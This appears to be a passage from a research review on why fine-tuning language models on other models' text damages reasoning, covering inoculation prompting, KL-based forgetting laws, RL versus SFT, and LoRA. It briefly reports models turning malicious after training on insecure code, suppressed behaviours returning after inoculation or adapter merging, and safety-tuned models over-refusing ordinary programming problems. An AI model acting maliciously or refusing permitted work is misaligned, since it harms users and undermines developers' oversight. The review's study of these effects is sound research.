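Inoculation prompting tests the explanation by training the model with an instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour, then removing the instruction at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

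Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere. The content of the instruction matters. They also trained a model on insecure code, which can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that its code often had subtle errors reduced this effect, while a very similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

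Prasanna and colleagues applied the idea to Llama-8B's style. They placed ten Alpaca questions with Llama-8B's answers in the system prompt of each training example, or put similar exchanges earlier in the conversation. If this context already led the students to write like Llama-8B, training would not need to make that style their default. As a control, they used ten questions with answers by Qwen-30B.

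This worked to some extent for Qwen-235B and DeepSeek but less well for Llama-70B and Qwen-4B. The control, which used Qwen-30B's answers, never prevented the damage. This suggests that giving the student just any fixed prompt to tie the damage to isn't enough, and that the prompt had to show the teacher's own writing.

Even so, the result doesn't separate the effects of style and surprise. Ten examples of Llama-8B's writing make its next answer easier to predict, so by Tan and colleagues' reasoning they should reduce the damage even if style is irrelevant. Inoculation also may not remove what the student has learned. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5 models, a suppressed behaviour came back more strongly when prompts put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. An inoculated student might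 therefore return to the teacher's style in conversations that resemble its training data.

### Whether a model can build on another model's reasoning

This explanation assumes that a model reasons badly in an unfamiliar style. Researchers can test a similar assumption without fine-tuning by giving one model the start of another model's solution and letting it finish the rest.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, picked problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and gave it the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On the mathematics problems that were this hard for all the tested models, none solved more than 9.2% with this help. The problems may have been too hard for the models, rather than the reasoning too unfamiliar. The models did no better when the help came from the teacher whose traces they had originally trained on, and that style should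 have been familiar.

Another result from Li and Goyal fits the style explanation better. They interrupted models partway through a problem with reasoning about a different question. Some models recovered and returned to the original problem, while others did not. Students trained on the traces of a teacher that recovered badly also recovered badly, even when every trace was correct. A student can evidently pick up a teacher's weak habits from correct solutions, which is part of what Prasanna and colleagues propose.

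*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that weaker models can make good use of other models' reasoning. Cheng, Chen and colleagues gave small models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning trace on AIME problems. In 88% of the cases where a small model could continue reasoning and eventually got the answer right, it first did so before the answer had appeared in the trace. When it had to answer immediately, it almost always needed to see the answer first. The small models could have solved some of these problems alone, but partial traces also raised overall accuracy.

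*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared help from a model in the same family with help from a model in another family. The table shows the percentage of problems solved from MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from. The paper measured "a quarter" of a solution by the accumulated log-probability of the model that wrote it, so it is not exactly a quarter of the length.

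| Start of the solution | Llama-8B finishes | Gemma-1B finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None (solves alone) | 47.8 | 36.3 |
| First quarter by Gemma-4B | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| First three-quarters by Gemma-4B | 63.8 | 55.3 |
| First quarter by Llama-70B | 42.2 | 36.2 |
| First three-quarters by Llama-70B | 50.1 | 42.0 |

Llama-8B did worse with a quarter of Gemma-4B's solution than it did alone, and Lu and colleagues attribute results like this to incompatible reasoning styles. But Llama-8B did even worse with a quarter of a solution from Llama-70B, which belongs to its own family. Both small models did better with Gemma-4B's partial solutions than with Llama-70B's, and Gemma-4B was also better than Llama-70B at solving the problems. The quality of the partial solutions seems to explain the results in the table at least as well as their style does.

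These experiments are also an imperfect test of the explanation. A model given the start of a solution it didn't write can return to its own way of reasoning as soon as it begins generating, but a fine-tuned student may no longer reason that way by default.

### Measuring style separately from damage

Most of the direct evidence for the style explanation comes from students trained on Llama-8B's text. Llama-8B is a poor choice of teacher for this purpose because it is weak at mathematics and the Llama models accounted for most of the link between a teacher's ability and the damage it did. The recovery, number-list and inoculation experiments would be more convincing if they gave the same results with Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 as the teacher.

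A deeper problem is that Prasanna and colleagues have no measure of style apart from examples such as Qwen's lost LaTeX, so they can call a change in style harmful if the student gets worse and harmless if it doesn't. In their own experiments, students trained on pirate talk they had written themselves did little or no worse, except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate talk. A very unfamiliar tone therefore did almost no harm. The students may still have broken problems up and checked them as before, but nobody measured this.

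Researchers could fix this by scoring style before they look at accuracy. They could train a classifier to tell the original student's solutions from the teacher's, using only problems that both had solved so that it could not separate them by their mistakes. They would then run the classifier on the fine-tuned student's solutions to measure any shift towards the teacher's style. Across many pairs of models, they could check whether this shift predicted the loss in accuracy better than perplexity or the teacher's ability did.

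In a second experiment, researchers could show the student several of the teacher's correct solutions, without fine-tuning it, and ask it to solve new problems in the same style. If its accuracy fell about as much as it does after fine-tuning, the style alone would be enough to explain the damage. If the student imitated the style convincingly and still solved the problems, fine-tuning must be causing some other harm.

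## The view that damage follows distance from the original model

Style is hard to measure, but researchers can measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model's outputs from the original model's. On this view, that distance predicts the damage, and the kind of training text makes little difference. Fine-tuning on Llama-8B's chat answers, a bank's intent labels or a set of chemistry explanations would harm a model for the same reason, and in proportion to how far it moved the model.

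### Two ways to learn the same task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor*. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, with the same prompts for both methods. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and received a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the team kept only those with the right final answer.

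The researchers trained dozens of copies with different learning rates and batch sizes, then kept those with the best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and forgetting to compare the methods at equal accuracy on the new task. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

The SFT copies lost a lot on these benchmarks, while the reinforcement-learning copies lost almost nothing. In mathematics, even a small gain for the SFT copies came with a sharp drop elsewhere. In chemistry and tool use, their losses were small at first, then grew much larger as they approached their best accuracy. Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when the team fine-tuned them on chemistry.

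Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain this. The model learns from its own answers, and it learns to avoid wrong ones. The team tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained on other models' right and wrong answers forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT. The protection therefore came from using the model's own answers.

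### A forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. This takes many training runs, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For digits, any answer of the same parity counted as correct, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the classifier on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

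Some SFT runs taught the network to call every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Others used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The two sets of labels gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when the team plotted forgetting against KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digit task, the SFT runs with either set of labels and the reinforcement-learning runs all fell on the same curve.

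The next table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each candidate accounted for in a quadratic fit (R²).

| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned‖original) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

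The distance between outputs predicted forgetting far better than the distance between weights, and the direction of the KL divergence hardly mattered. In the language models, distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The team attributes this weaker fit to noisy measurements and notes that the errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't rule out that something other than distance could explain part of the remaining 29%.

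If distance is the cause, SFT should cause very little forgetting when its examples keep the model close to the original. In the small network, the team could calculate the set of fully correct labels closest to the network's original outputs. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels written by a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. The training method therefore mattered only through the outputs it led to.

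Other work shows the same tendency in language models. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on GSM8K with settings from gentle to aggressive, their safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence per token grew. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate, which usually moves a model less, avoids much of the general damage from SFT.

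### How a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.6, correct answer B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. Three kinds of training could make it always answer correctly. It could learn from its own correct answers in the proportions it writes them, from a teacher that always writes A, or from a teacher that always writes B. The table gives each trained model's distance from the original in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

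| Training data | A | B | KL(tuned‖original) | KL(original‖tuned), with 1% left on each dropped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correct answers | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 2.30 | 3.25 |

Both teachers' answers are always correct, but training on answers from the teacher that writes B moves the model more than six times as far as training on the model's own correct answers would.

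No fully correct model can be closer to the original than the one in the first row. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers, and an original distribution p,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p given a correct answer) − log p(correct).

The last term is −log 0.7 = 0.36 whatever q is. The first term is zero only if q keeps A and B in their original ratio of six to one, which happens when the model discards its wrong answers and changes nothing else. Shenfeld and colleagues extend this to repeated steps of reinforcement learning and prove that the process converges to the closest fully correct model. The proof needs assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet.

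The worked example and the theory both use KL(tuned‖original), whereas the forgetting law uses KL(original‖tuned). All three distances in the example would be infinite under the second measure, because the tuned model never gives the wrong answer that the original gave 30% of the time. Real models give every answer at least a little probability. If each dropped answer keeps 1%, the distances are finite and in the same order, so the mismatch doesn't undermine the argument.

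### Why reinforcement learning keeps old abilities

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between SFT and reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After SFT on solutions from a larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on Countdown and lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 60.4 points on Countdown and lost none on the other tasks.

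This result surprised them because of another way to describe the two methods. Imagine an ideal model that has both the old knowledge and the new skill. SFT reduces KL(ideal‖model), which is known as forward KL. This is large wherever the ideal model puts probability and the trained model doesn't, so SFT tends to spread a model out to cover everything. Reinforcement learning reduces KL(model‖ideal), or reverse KL. This is large only where the trained model puts probability that the ideal model doesn't, so the trained model can settle on one part of the ideal distribution and ignore the rest. On that reasoning, reinforcement learning should be the method that abandons old abilities. (These distances run to the ideal model, not to the original one as in the forgetting law.)

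Chen and colleagues simulated the problem with bell curves on a line. The ideal distribution has a large peak at −3, for old knowledge, and a smaller one at 3.5, for the new task. In the first simulation, the model is a single bell curve that starts near the old peak, so it must leave that peak to reach the new one. Training with forward KL stretches the curve so that part of it stays near the old peak, while training with reverse KL moves more of it to the new one. When the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, which matches the usual expectation that forward KL forgets less.

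In the second simulation, the model has two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5, and this time forward KL does more damage than reverse KL. Reverse KL moves the spare curve to the new peak and leaves the other almost where it was. Forward KL stretches the spare curve, then takes probability from the old one, and loses 0.12 of the overlap. Forward KL trains only on samples from the new peak, so nothing in its data keeps the old curve in place. Reverse KL trains on the model's own samples, most of which fall near the old peak, where the model already almost matches the ideal.

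A language model can produce many kinds of output, so the second simulation is probably the better analogy. But its result depends on having a spare curve near the new peak. When Chen and colleagues moved the peak further away, reverse KL started to cause forgetting as well. Reinforcement learning may therefore protect a model mainly when the new behaviour is close to something it can already do. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also found that learning from the model's own attempts prevented forgetting only when combined with large-scale pretraining and LoRA.

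### Where the law weakens

Chen and colleagues also tested the forgetting law on their two smallest models. They compared reinforcement learning, SFT on a larger Llama model's answers, and SFT on correct answers the student wrote before training. Each cell shows the KL divergence from the original model on the new task, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Student | Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
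|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT, own answers | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| | SFT, teacher's answers | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1254.7 / 24.2 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | SFT, own answers | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| | SFT, teacher's answers | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

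Across all 18 runs, the correlation between distance and forgetting was 0.52, which Chen and colleagues call moderate. That figure slightly understates the relationship, because distances on Countdown are many times larger than on the other tasks. Within each task, the same data give correlations of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90.

However, most of that agreement comes from the contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT. The table also allows six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, each with the same student and task, and in four of them the copy that moved further forgot less. The law therefore did no better than chance on the kind of comparison a developer has to make when choosing between two sets of fine-tuning examples.

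Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law with documents instead of questions and answers. They trained models on 5,000 invented news articles or 3,226 biomedical documents. For two of the models, they compared the KL divergence on the training data with the drops in score on IFEval and a set of hard mathematics problems. The four correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 for the news articles, and three of the four were negative for the biomedical documents. Each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned models, so its magnitude would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and none does. These results don't support the law, but they are too weak to refute it.

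A better predictor of the losses was how much each skill had improved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 27.4% on the hard mathematics problems before post-training and 49.9% after it. Fine-tuning on the news articles lowered the score to 24.5%. Across seven benchmarks, the gain from post-training and the loss from fine-tuning correlated at 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and at 0.56 in Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. Both quantities are calculated from the post-trained score, which inflates these correlations somewhat. Even so, they suggest that the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model matters as well as the distance. Much of a reasoning model's skill comes from post-training, so it could lose a lot if fine-tuning moved it back toward its earlier state.

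Padmanabhan and colleagues also tried penalizing KL divergence from the original model, which should help if that distance causes the damage. After training on the news task, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 36.2% on mathematics with the penalty and 23.9% without it, compared with 37.2% originally. For the 7B model, the penalty raised the score only from 24.5% to 27.6%. A penalty applied to one kind of text might fail because the model can still diverge from the original on other kinds.

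### Distance on which prompts

The forgetting law uses distance measured on the new task because developers can't test every old ability. But whether a model gets worse at mathematics depends on how its answers to mathematics problems change. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on distance measured on the old task. According to the same paper, penalizing distance on the new task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

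A limit of this kind gives the distance view its best argument about reasoning models. On a test with right and wrong answers, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, caps the fall in accuracy at

√(D/2),

where D is KL(original‖tuned) over whole responses to the test questions. D is the sum of the divergences at each token, so longer responses usually have a larger D. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model by 0.0001 nats per token on average. Over a 10-token answer, D is 0.001 and accuracy can fall by at most 2.2 points. Over a 10,000-token trace, D is 1 and the cap is 71 points. The real fall may be much smaller, but a shift too slight to affect a short answer can still be large enough to spoil a long trace. This would explain why Prasanna and colleagues' students kept their MMLU scores and did badly on olympiad problems, without any appeal to style.

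The same team's other experiments are harder to reconcile with a law that predicts damage from distance on the new task. Each two-mode student had only one distance from the original model on its training data, so that distance can't explain why the student got worse at mathematics only under the teacher's tag. Students that learned to talk like a pirate presumably moved far from the original model on chat prompts, yet they lost little or no mathematical ability.

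Distance measured on mathematics problems might still account for both results. A two-mode student under its own tag and a pirate student may both have solved problems almost exactly as before, but nobody measured this. The view explains less in this form, because a student whose solutions haven't changed can't have become worse at solving problems. It leaves open why some chat data changes a model's mathematics and other chat data doesn't, and the answer may well involve style. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how a larger shift on the new task disrupts older abilities.

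### Evidence from reasoning models

In their language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues used a model that wasn't trained to write a separate reasoning trace. Their tests of forgetting didn't include competition mathematics, where off-model training does the most harm. Their two methods in the mathematics experiment also differed in a second way, because the SFT copies learned DeepSeek-R1's way of reasoning from its solutions, whereas the reinforcement-learning copies kept their own. The unfamiliar-reasoning explanation therefore predicts the same outcome as the distance view.

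The most relevant test on a reasoning model is de la Fuente and Conmy's comparison of teachers. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B did far less harm than those by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Damage increased with the student's average loss on each teacher's text before training, so text to which the student assigned lower probability did more harm.

De la Fuente and Conmy describe this comparison as observational because the teacher's identity and its distance from the student varied together. Qwen3.6-27B belongs to the student's own family, so its text is both more probable to the student and closer to the student's style. The students may also have learned different amounts of the intended behaviour, concern for animal welfare. Qwen3.6-27B did less damage than GPT-4.1, but its student also scored lower on a five-point scale of that concern (1.65, against 2.03 for GPT-4.1's student).

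*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* seems to contradict this result, since it found only a weak link between the perplexity of a teacher's text and the damage. The two findings can both be right, because the student's average loss on a teacher's text has two parts:

average loss = unpredictability of the teacher's text + KL(teacher‖student).

Only the second part of the loss measures distance between models. On Prasanna and colleagues' number lists, the loss comes almost entirely from the first part. When several teachers rewrite the same drafts, the first part probably varies less between teachers, so the loss indicates distance better. The forgetting law uses how far a student has moved by the end of training, which neither team reported.

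### Separating distance from style

Researchers could separate the effect of the teacher's identity from the effect of distance by choosing among the teacher's answers. One teacher would write twenty answers to each prompt. The student would train on the answers to which it assigns the highest probability in one run, and on those to which it assigns the lowest in another. A second pair of runs would use two different teachers, with answers chosen so that the student assigns both sets equal probability. If distance causes the damage, the amount of damage should differ only within the first pair. Choosing likely answers will also favour the student's own style to some extent, so researchers would need to score style separately, for example with a classifier like the one proposed in the previous section. They should also compare students that have learned the intended behaviour equally well.

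A second experiment would repeat the test that worked in the small network, where runs with different labels fell on one curve. Researchers would train separate copies of a reasoning model on Llama-8B's answers, Claude's answers and its own pirate talk, saving checkpoints throughout training. For each checkpoint, they would plot accuracy on competition mathematics against KL(original‖tuned) on the same kind of problem. They can estimate this distance with little compute by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to solutions written by the original. If all the checkpoints fell on one curve, that would support the view that damage follows distance. If the models trained on pirate talk solved more problems than the others at the same distance, the kind of change would matter too.

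## The view that updates overwrite shared weights, and whether LoRA prevents it

A model uses many of the same weights for chat and for mathematics. According to the shared-weights explanation, fine-tuning damages reasoning when it changes weights that reasoning depends on. If so, a small change in the right place should do less harm than a large one spread across the model. LoRA seems suited to making small changes because it restricts each one to a few directions, but experiments on whether it protects reasoning models have had mixed results.

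### When two skills share a direction

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by matrices of weights. A rank-1 LoRA update adds a matrix baᵀ to one of these matrices, which changes its output for an input x by b(a·x). The vector a determines which inputs the update affects, and b determines what it adds to the output.

Suppose the input x has only two numbers and is always (1, 0) for math problems. If a is (0.6, 0.8), then a·x is 0.6, and the update adds 60% of b to the output on every math problem. If a is (0, 1), then a·x is zero, and the output on math problems stays the same however large b is.

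The angle between a and the mathematics input is 53° in the first case and 90° in the second. A real skill uses many directions, which span a subspace. Principal angles measure how close two subspaces are. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and each further angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. The example has only one principal angle because each subspace is a single line. In higher dimensions, the smallest angle can make two subspaces seem closer than they are overall. For example, two perpendicular walls of a room have a smallest principal angle of 0° because they share the line where they meet.

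The overwriting view is compatible with the results for the two-mode students in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, which got worse at mathematics only under the teacher's tag. The tag changes the inputs to later layers, so an update could affect mathematics in one mode but not the other. Nobody has measured whether this happened.

There is some evidence that learning one skill can disturb the internal mechanisms behind others. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* examined what changed inside models when training on worked reasoning made them worse at general tasks. The training repurposed for reasoning some features (internal signals) that were present both before and after it, and suppressed others that only the original models had. This report concerns the reverse case, in which fine-tuning damages reasoning, but the same mechanisms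 could work in both directions.

### A forgetting law that points the other way

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes a formula for how much a model forgets of one task when it learns another with LoRA:

forgetting = m(1 − cos²θ) + k,

where θ is the smallest principal angle between the subspaces spanned by the two tasks' gradients, and m and k are constants fitted to the data. In Steele's synthetic experiments m was 1.93 and k was −0.07.

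Since m is positive, the formula predicts the most forgetting when the tasks are at right angles, which is the opposite of the two-dimensional example. Steele acknowledges this and suggests that the more distinct tasks in these experiments were also easier to forget. The mathematics behind the formula doesn't settle the matter. It starts from a standard approximation for the change in the old task's loss after an update Δ,

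change ≈ g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient of the old loss and H describes its curvature. Turning Δ away from g shrinks the first term, so this part of the argument favours separation. The positive slope comes from the fit.

The law fits very closely on synthetic tasks, where Steele generated gradients at chosen angles (a correlation of 0.994). On real images, which Steele split into ten tasks, pairs of tasks with larger angles showed less forgetting, the opposite of what the law predicts (a correlation of −0.51). When Steele analyzed the layers separately, the correlation had the expected sign in six of seven. Steele notes that with only eight to ten pairs of tasks, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.9. The real tests used an image classifier and RoBERTa-base, a small model that classifies text. Neither model generates text, so the law is a weak guide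 to where a developer should put an update in a reasoning model.

### Intruder dimensions and repeated patches

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared how LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model's weight matrices. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. After full fine-tuning, the strongest pieces closely resembled the original ones. After LoRA, some of the strongest pieces had directions unlike any in the original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these pieces intruder dimensions.

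A direction can be nearly perpendicular to all the original ones because there are so many of them. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a vector can have a cosine similarity of only 1/64, or 0.016, with every one of 4,096 perpendicular directions. The original matrix barely distinguishes such a direction from others, but ordinary inputs can still have a component along it, and the new piece then changes the output.

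To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the team weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. They measured forgetting as the increase in loss on text like the model's original training data. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, cutting the intruder dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original pieces of similar strength increased forgetting. This is much better evidence than a correlation, and it suggests some of the damage LoRA does has little to do with learning the new task.

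LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning after one task, but at high learning rates it produced more intruder dimensions and could forget more. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. But here LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each new task added intruder dimensions to those left by earlier tasks.

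A developer who patches a deployed model with LoRA every few weeks and merges each patch would be following the same procedure. A test after the first patch could show almost no damage and still be a poor guide to the damage after the tenth. It is uncertain how strongly this applies to reasoning models, because RoBERTa-base is small and learned a different classification task each time, whereas successive safety patches might resemble one another. The effect of rank isn't settled even for RoBERTa-base. In Steele's sequence of five tasks, the model lost 8.8 points to forgetting at rank 4, 11.1 at rank 8 and 10.8 at rank 16, so the lowest rank did no worse than the others.

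Both studies suggest keeping adapters separate. If the original weights stay frozen and each task loads its own adapter, updates from different tasks don't accumulate. This works for a tool that does one job at a time, but it doesn't help when a model needs all its corrections in every conversation.

### Merging adapters can bring traces back

Developers can also train several adapters independently and add them together. Xu, Min and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* that, for simple linear classifiers, the merged classifier still gets every task's training examples right if the tasks' inputs are nearly perpendicular. Reasoning and instruction following in a language model may not be so neatly separated.

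Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained two rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-14B, one on medical text and one on medical instructions. The merged weights were

W = W₀ + sΔ₁ + (1 − s)Δ₂,

where Δ₁ is the text adapter's update, Δ₂ is the instruction adapter's, and s runs from 0 to 1. As s rose, the model began to write reasoning tags even when the prompt prohibited them. The instruction adapter had suppressed the traces without removing the model's ability to produce them.

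Zou attributes their return to a conflict between the adapters in the model's last six to ten layers. The formula allows a simpler explanation, because at s = 0.4 the instruction adapter has only 60% of its original strength, so its suppression would weaken even if the text adapter did nothing. Zou also reports 3 to 15 times as many responses with signs of reasoning, but this figure compares the text adapter alone (s = 1) with the instruction adapter alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of combining them. Adding both adapters at full strength would be a better test.

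The measurements also count surface markers such as "Step 1:", which the medical training data may have contained. They don't show whether the returning traces led to better answers. Under either explanation, a patch that controls when a model reasons may stop working after a developer merges it with another patch.

### LoRA on refusals

The best evidence that LoRA protects reasoning comes from *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025). They wanted to avoid the safety tax, the reasoning accuracy a model loses when it learns to be safer. They fine-tuned three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Each training example paired a harmful request with the thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal.

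Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but clearly worse at reasoning. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe, while their scores on AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of programming problems stayed close to the original. The 14B model scored slightly lower on programming and the 8B model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7B model improved slightly. LoRA training ran for ten epochs and full fine-tuning for five, so LoRA's advantage didn't come from less training.

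Xue and Mirzasoleiman also varied the update's rank and which layers it changed in the 14B model. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Changing the middle 16 of 48 layers worked better than changing 16 earlier or later ones. Full fine-tuning had changed most layers along many directions, with a stable rank (the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value) of about 40 to 100. The shared-weights explanation predicts these results if refusing needs only one direction and the other changes are unnecessary.

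Their theory suggests a way for fine-tuning to overwrite a skill that doesn't overlap with the new one at all. They model each skill as a linear map and place the two in perpendicular subspaces. The new task's data still contain a little noise along the old skill's directions, and the correct answers ignore that noise. If full fine-tuning runs to the end, it therefore reduces the weights in those directions to zero and erases the old skill. A low-rank update can't change everything, so it spends its rank where the new task gains most. In the model, the share of the old skill that LoRA loses is at most about

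surplus rank / intrinsic dimension of the old skill,

where surplus rank is the rank beyond what the new task needs, and intrinsic dimension is the stable rank of the old skill's map. With a surplus of 3, a skill of dimension 118.5 loses at most 2.5%, while one of dimension 15.5 could lose 19%. LoRA should therefore work best when the old skill is complex and the new one simple.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA lost its advantage when they taught refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which doesn't reason in a separate trace. They take this as support for their explanation, since following instructions is presumably simpler than reasoning. But that model is also much smaller than the others, and they didn't measure the dimension of either skill.

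Over-refusal is another reason to hesitate before concluding that LoRA preserved weights that full fine-tuning overwrote. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary programming problems. Refusals score zero, so they account for some of the apparent loss of reasoning. LoRA may have helped partly by teaching the models to refuse more selectively. Scoring only the problems that a model attempted would separate over-refusal from loss of reasoning.

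### LoRA on another model's code traces

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, including its full reasoning traces. Full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 25.4% to 22.1% on LiveCodeBench-Pro and from 18.8% to 8.7% on OJBench, another set of competition programming problems. Rank-8 LoRA did significantly worse than full fine-tuning on both.

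Other experiments fall between these results. In one pair of runs by de la Fuente and Conmy, the student scored 48.0% on GPQA Diamond after LoRA and 50.5% after full fine-tuning. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the gap is about five answers and could easily be chance. At any rank, LoRA did nothing to stop Li and Debnath's model from skipping its reasoning.

The next table compares the two experiments that conflict most directly.

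| | Refusals | Code traces |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Models of 7B to 14B that learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces | Qwen3-8B |
| Training text | One-line thought and a refusal | Full traces and solutions by gpt-oss-120b |
| Length of each example | Short | More than 7,500 tokens on average |
| Passes through the data | 10 with LoRA, 5 with full fine-tuning | Up to 9 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
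| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 |
| Scale of the update (α/r) | 16 | 2 |
| Tests | Mathematics, science and programming | Programming |
| LoRA compared with full fine-tuning | Less damage | More damage |

The learning rate can't explain the conflict by itself, because it was the same in both experiments and for both methods. The number of passes was also similar for LoRA, but the amount of text was not. Huang and colleagues used 80,000 examples in their main runs, so one pass covered at least 600 million tokens of a teacher's writing.

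The most important difference is probably what the students had to learn. To refuse, a model has to recognise a harmful request and switch to a stock reply, and the rest of its behaviour can stay the same. Training on code traces changes how the model reasons at every step, and the tests require that same reasoning. An update meant to change that reasoning cannot avoid the weights used for it, however well the update is placed.

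This explains why LoRA failed to protect Qwen3-8B, but not why it did worse than full fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest that adapting to a different style takes large changes, which a rank-8 update may be too limited to make. Their training curves give this some support. When they fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on traces it had written jointly with the teacher, its programming scores first fell, recovered by the third pass and then kept improving. LoRA may have changed the student enough to disrupt its own way of reasoning, but not enough for its scores to recover. The constant α/r, which scales the update, was also only 2 here, compared with 16 in the refusal experiment, so the code adapter probably learned more slowly at the same learning rate. If this explanation is right, a higher rank, a larger scale or longer training should let LoRA match full fine-tuning on the same traces, but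 Huang and colleagues didn't report such runs.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the student model. Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models in the refusal experiment, on gpt-oss-120b's code traces, and its OJBench score rose from 5.8% to 11.4%. They suggest that Qwen3-8B had more thorough post-training and therefore more capability to lose. If so, testing LoRA only on the DeepSeek-trained models could make it look safer than it would be on a model like Qwen3-8B.

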